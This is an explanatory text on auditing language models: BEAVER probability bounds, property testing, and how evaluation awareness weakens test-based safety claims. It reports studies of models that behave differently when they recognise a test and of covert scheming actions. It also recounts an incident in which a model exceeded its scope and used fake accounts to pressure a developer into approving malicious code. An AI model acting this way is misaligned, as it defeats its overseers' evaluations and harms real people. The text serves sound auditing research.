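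BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. At each step, it takes the most probable unprocessed one. If the answer is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, the oracle checks whether it is acceptable. The total probability of the answers confirmed as acceptable is a lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer. One minus the total for the answers confirmed as unacceptable is an upper bound.

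In a toy example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model responds to a request to list all the files in a folder. It should answer with a harmless command, and any answer that contains "rm", which deletes files, is unacceptable. The first run of the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, with 0.13 for everything else. BEAVER expands "ls" first and continues until no unresolved item has a probability above 0.08:

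| Complete answer checked | Probability | Verdict | Bounds on an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 0 to 1 |
| ls -la | 0.30 | acceptable | 0.30 to 1 |
| ls | 0.18 | acceptable | 0.48 to 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | acceptable | 0.58 to 1 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | unacceptable | 0.58 to 0.91 |

This takes eight runs of the model. The remaining 0.33 is spread over items BEAVER has not resolved. The bounds are sound after every step, because each possible answer either has a verdict, is waiting for one, or begins with an unexpanded partial answer. A partial answer's probability equals the total probability of all answers that begin with it, so the bounds account for those answers without listing them.

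The order of the steps is also the best possible for a given tolerance. An answer can't be more probable than its beginning, so any method that resolves everything with probability above 0.08 has to expand every partial answer above 0.08, and BEAVER expands only those.

### From certified prompts to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The possible failures were leaking email addresses from a published archive, writing insecure code, and continuing a sentence in a toxic way. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with a system prompt that pushed the model to misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was below 90 per cent.

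The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample from a larger set, so the number certified as risky can be used to estimate a minimum for the whole set. If BEAVER certifies 103 of the 300, the Clopper–Pearson interval implies with 95 per cent confidence that it would certify at least 29.0 per cent of the whole set. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts is at least as high as the share BEAVER would certify. The table gives the number certified, with this minimum share in brackets.

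| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45.2%) | 103 (29.0%) | 54 (13.8%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (42.6%) | 117 (33.4%) | 281 (90.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48.2%) | 120 (34.4%) | 262 (83.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (46.5%) | 97 (27.1%) | 93 (25.8%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (44.5%) | 155 (45.9%) | 279 (89.5%) |

For comparison, the researchers sampled answers at random and added up the probabilities of the different answers they saw. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did, with less than a quarter as many runs of the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified 279 prompts, while sampling certified 34. Much of the sampling is wasted on repeated answers. On the short email answers, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

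BEAVER is much better at proving that a prompt is risky than at proving that violations are rare. Even a prompt certified as safe may produce an unacceptable answer one time in ten. On the toxicity task, BEAVER left an average of between 21 and 39 percentage points of probability unresolved, far too much to support a claim about one answer in a million. A model that refuses can also be hard to certify, because it can phrase a refusal in so many ways that each is too improbable for BEAVER to reach. In a related test, a reasoning model decided to refuse in 301 of its chains of reasoning, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe for only one of those chains.

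The number of partial answers also grows quickly with length, and the experiments limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. Each prompt took about two minutes on the two tasks with the 32-token limit. Most outside auditors could not run BEAVER on a closed model, because it needs the model's full next-token probabilities.

### One-sided bounds and a language for certificates

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but add up only the probabilities of harmful answers. To find these answers sooner, they prioritise partial answers whose activations resemble those of known harmful answers. The guarantee holds even if this resemblance is an unreliable guide, because they add the exact probability of each harmful answer they find.

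In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With about 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling found no harmful answer and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 per cent for the probability of one. The tree search raised the lower end to about 4 in 10 million, which proves that harmful answers would occur if enough people sent that prompt. It also returns examples that a developer can use for training. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the lower bound was only about 2 in 100 trillion, too low to show that a harmful answer is likely even over a billion requests.

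A lower bound on harm can never show that a model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues report that their own implementation of this method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did with the same budget.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is about how to specify the distribution of prompts. In its language, also called Lumos, an auditor writes a short program that generates a random prompt, sends it to the model and returns true or false. Lumos runs the program n times and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval.

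One example uses a graph that links related, potentially harmful questions. The program picks a random question, moves to a linked one, then to another it has not used. It asks the three questions in one conversation and returns true if a judge finds all three answers safe. The interval therefore covers the rate of safe conversations over the whole graph. For the runs to be independent, the judge must start afresh each time and not change between runs.

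Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on driving scenes with right turns in the rain. The model gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90 per cent of the time. They also used BEAVER inside a Lumos program and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Writing the distribution of inputs as a program lets other people read it and object to it, but does not make it realistic.

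### Property testing in theoretical computer science

In theoretical computer science, a property tester examines only a small part of a large object, such as a function's outputs on a few inputs. This is different from running property-based tests. The tester must accept functions that have the property and, with high probability, reject those that are ε-far from it. A function is ε-far if its outputs would have to change on at least a share ε of the inputs for it to have the property. The tester may give either verdict on functions that violate the property but are closer than that.

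To test the property "every output is acceptable", the tester can check 3/ε random inputs and reject the model if any output is bad. By the rule of three, a model that is ε-far from the property, meaning that it fails on at least a fraction ε of inputs, will pass with a probability of at most about 5 per cent. Testing 10,000 inputs can therefore distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on at least 0.03 per cent of inputs, but it gives no such guarantee for models with failure rates between zero and 0.03 per cent.

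The network s from the section on property-based testing is not monotone, because its output wrongly decreases where x1 exceeds 0.999. Changing its outputs on that 0.1 per cent of inputs would make it monotone, so a tester with ε at 1 per cent may accept it. Likewise, a model with a rare trigger differs on very few inputs from a model without one.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an untrusted developer can reduce an auditor's work. To check a developer's claim that a model is 90 per cent accurate to within a margin g, an auditor working alone needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g². In a simple protocol, the auditor chooses that many random prompts, the developer reports a result for each, and the auditor rechecks only a random sample proportional to 1/g. If the developer has shifted the average by g, at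 least a share g of the reported results are false, and 3/g random checks will probably find one. For a margin of 1 percentage point, and ignoring constant factors, the developer makes about 10,000 evaluations and the auditor about 300.

Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better. Their protocol also allows for evaluators who disagree, as human graders often do. If the auditor's and the developer's scores differ by 3 percentage points on average, the protocol works only for margins above 6 points.

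The saving applies to claims about fairly common outcomes, such as accuracy. An auditor working alone already needs only about 3/g tests to check a claim of no violations, so the developer's help would not reduce the order of magnitude. Checking for violations at a rate of one in a million still takes millions of evaluations.

### The assumed distribution and oracle

Every bound in this section on a model's failure rate depends on the distribution of prompts. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the bound weakens by at most a factor of ten, for example from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. An attacker can exceed any such limit by sending one failing prompt repeatedly. A model that recognises tests can also pass all of them and behave differently in use.

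The bound also depends on what fraction of real violations the oracle detects. If it detects only half, 10,000 clean verdicts support a bound of 6 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10,000.

BEAVER's bounds are exact only relative to its oracles, which were a list of leaked addresses, a set of code patterns and a toxicity classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine all benchmarking. That argument is fair when comparing BEAVER with other tests, but it doesn't make the oracles more accurate. If the classifier misses a politely worded insult, BEAVER adds the insult's probability to the total for acceptable answers.

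## Models that behave differently when they are tested

A bound calculated from clean test runs applies to a deployed model only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Engineers can usually assume this of ordinary software, because a sorting function, for example, has no information about who called it or why.

The best-known case of a product designed to behave differently when tested is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted them with software that recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars emitted in normal driving.

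Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training text can include descriptions of benchmarks and safety evaluations. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model also changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, it undermines every audit method that infers a property from observed runs, including mined rules, learned automata and statistical bounds. A proof over the whole input domain is unaffected, because it covers inputs with and without signs of a test.

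### How recognition weakens a bound

Suppose a model violates a property with probability p when it takes a conversation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. Let r be the share of tests it recognises, and q the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests. The violation rate is then (1 − r)p in tests and (1 − q)p in use, so violations are

(1 − q) / (1 − r)

times as common in use as in tests. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this ratio is 9. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 for the tests, but the bound for real use is 27 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests give no bound at all. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it can only reweight situations that occur in the test.

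If r and q are equal, the ratio is 1. For example, a model that suspects a test in half of real conversations and half of test conversations behaves the same in both settings. An auditor therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how well it distinguishes tests from real use.

### How often models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. Both people and models found evaluations easier to recognise in agent tasks than in chats.

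Smaller models are worse at recognising when they are being tested. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714.

Developers usually report instead how often a model remarks during a test that it might be in one. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a rate of about 13 per cent in conversations with an automated auditor. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 58 per cent of its own scenarios, compared with 22 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. The difference between 13 and 58 per cent for the same model suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenarios.

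Remarks are also an unreliable measure of recognition. A model can recognise a test without saying so, or mention that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Training could make the remarks rarer without changing what the model recognises. These figures are for models more than a year old, and newer ones may recognise more tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

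### What recognition does to behaviour

The evidence suggests that models can behave either better or worse when they recognise a test, though the usual worry is that they behave better. When Nayan and colleagues presented requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. Of the 140 framing effects they measured on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 21 were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. If each comparison used the common 5 per cent threshold, about seven would be significant by chance, so some of the effects are probably real.

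*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) suggests one reason for the mixed results. It finds that models are more likely to comply with a request when their written reasoning treats it as a test of capabilities. A model has a reason to answer if it expects to be graded on ability, but to refuse if it expects to be graded on safety. Even large effects could therefore cancel out in an average over both kinds of reasoning.

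In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. These models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which Großmann takes as a sign that evaluation awareness can inflate measured safety. Another possible explanation is that reading about safety evaluations makes a model more cautious in general. General caution, unlike recognition of tests, would also raise refusals of harmful requests that don't resemble a benchmark.

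More direct evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in which Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also found that written reasoning that showed awareness of an alignment test made covert actions less common, while reasoning that showed no such awareness made them more common. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised the tests, so the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

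### Pairs of tasks that differ only in the cue

The claim that a model behaves the same with and without signs of a test is a noninterference property, so an auditor can check it by comparing two versions of a task. One version contains a cue that suggests a test, such as a folder named after a benchmark, and the other does not. The auditor runs the model many times on each version and compares how often the behaviour being audited occurs.

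The number of runs depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose a model refuses 97 per cent of certain requests when a test cue is present and 94 per cent when it is not. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates a and b at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each version needs about

7.84 · (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

independent runs, which is 745 here. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000, as they might be for a more serious behaviour, each version needs about 7,800 runs.

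Showing that a cue makes little difference is harder than detecting a difference. If the 745 runs of each version produce exactly the expected refusal rates, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the cue has an effect, but it doesn't quite show that the effect is within a tolerance of five points.

A detected difference may have a cause other than recognising a test. The words "this is hypothetical" change the request, and a person might also answer a hypothetical question more freely. Even an irrelevant change can affect a model's answers, as the metamorphic tests with extra spaces showed. The auditor therefore needs control pairs that differ by a similar amount of text unrelated to testing, and should compare the cue's effect with the effect of these changes.

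Finding no difference can also be misleading, because the model may behave well in both versions if it recognises both as tests. An implausibly convenient temptation in the task may give the test away even without the folder name. An auditor can check for this by asking the model, in separate runs, how likely each version is to be a test. If it gives the same answer for both, the auditor hasn't varied the model's belief that it is being tested, as intended. This check relies on the model answering honestly, and the question may itself make the model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have.

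The auditor should also look at the results for each kind of task separately. If a cue makes the model refuse safety questions more often and answer capability questions more often, the two effects can cancel out in the total.

### Comparing tests with real use

Volkswagen's software was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Auditors can run a similar check on a language model by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in records of real conversations. These records contain no test cues that need to be removed. If a behaviour is much more common in them than in the tests, auditors have a reason to distrust the tests.

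The comparison is harder than it was for cars, because the tasks differ as well as the setting. Real users rarely ask for the things that safety tests concentrate on, so a low rate of harm in the records may only mean that few people tried to cause any. Deployed models also often have filters and instructions that the tested version lacks. Auditors know what to look for in a test, but an automated monitor has to find violations among millions of real conversations, and any it misses make the rate in use look lower than it is.

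Replaying real requests in a test gives the model the same tasks it gets in real use. This works for single questions, but an agent also sees files, websites and replies from other people, and a copy of these may be incomplete or out of date in ways the model can detect.

Evaluators can instead put the model in a real environment, but then its mistakes can cause real harm. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on during a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

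This result doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, partly because the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. A model that identifies its surroundings as simulated might also do things it would avoid in a setting it identified as real, so bad behaviour in a test is no more certain to carry over to real use than good behaviour is.

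XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. More clean runs of the same test wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict them. Paired tests, with and without cues that the model is being evaluated, could help, because better training should improve behaviour in both cases.

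### Suppressing the model's representation of a test

Someone with access to a model's weights can also try to change whether the model represents its situation as a test, without changing the task. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) checked this method on a model whose true behaviour they knew.

Researchers first trained a model on documents stating that it uses type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means a test. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote type hints more often when a prompt looked like a test. This behaviour is harmless, but a program can detect it reliably, so the study largely avoids the oracle problem.

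Next, they calculated a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations, to shift the model away from treating a prompt as a test. They calculated it from the original model, before either stage of training. Adding the vector made the trained model behave as if deployed, even when the cue was present. Using the original model matters because an auditor of a real model could not use examples of the hidden behaviour to construct the vector.

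Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found that suppressing these representations increased misaligned behaviour in some cases. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it recognises a test, but adding a vector to a model's activations can also make it less cautious or less coherent in general. Auditors can check for such side effects by adding random vectors of the same size, and by applying the original vector during ordinary tasks where the behaviour should not change.

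If steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the vector may have failed to suppress that recognition. Hua and colleagues could tell which was true by removing the cue and observing how their model behaved without it, but an auditor of a real model has no such baseline. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* adds that reducing total evaluation awareness is an unreliable goal, because different ideas about a test affect behaviour differently. For example, a model could look safer when the idea of a capability test is suppressed and more dangerous when the idea of a safety test is.

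### METR's review of a claim about whole models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes the kind of global claim that all these tests are meant to support. Anthropic argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument has eight numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without being detected, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes.

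Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of undetected misalignment. It considers severe "pervasive" misalignment very unlikely. For "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This distinction is hard to apply to a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The model's misalignment depends on context, but it could be present in nearly all real use and still be absent from the alignment assessment that Anthropic cites as evidence against pervasive misalignment.

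Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

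An auditor can consistently think that a risk is low and that the evidence for this is poor. Suppose the auditor starts with a 5 per cent probability that a model is misaligned, and expects a well-aligned model to pass an assessment 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the probability of misalignment to about 0.5 per cent. But if a misaligned model would pass 90 per cent of the time because it recognises the assessment, a pass reduces the probability only to about 4.6 per cent. The auditor would still think the model is probably aligned, but almost entirely because of the starting estimate.

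Limited capabilities are more reassuring, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its goals. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment.

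The October review is also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe it as relatively lightweight, assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing such claims is premature because companies seldom make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and because it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's numbered claims are easier to examine than a general assurance, but an auditor can't check "very unlikely" just by running the model. An outside evaluator could refute a much narrower claim, such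 as that removing the test cues from a published set of tasks changes the rate of a specified behaviour by less than one percentage point.
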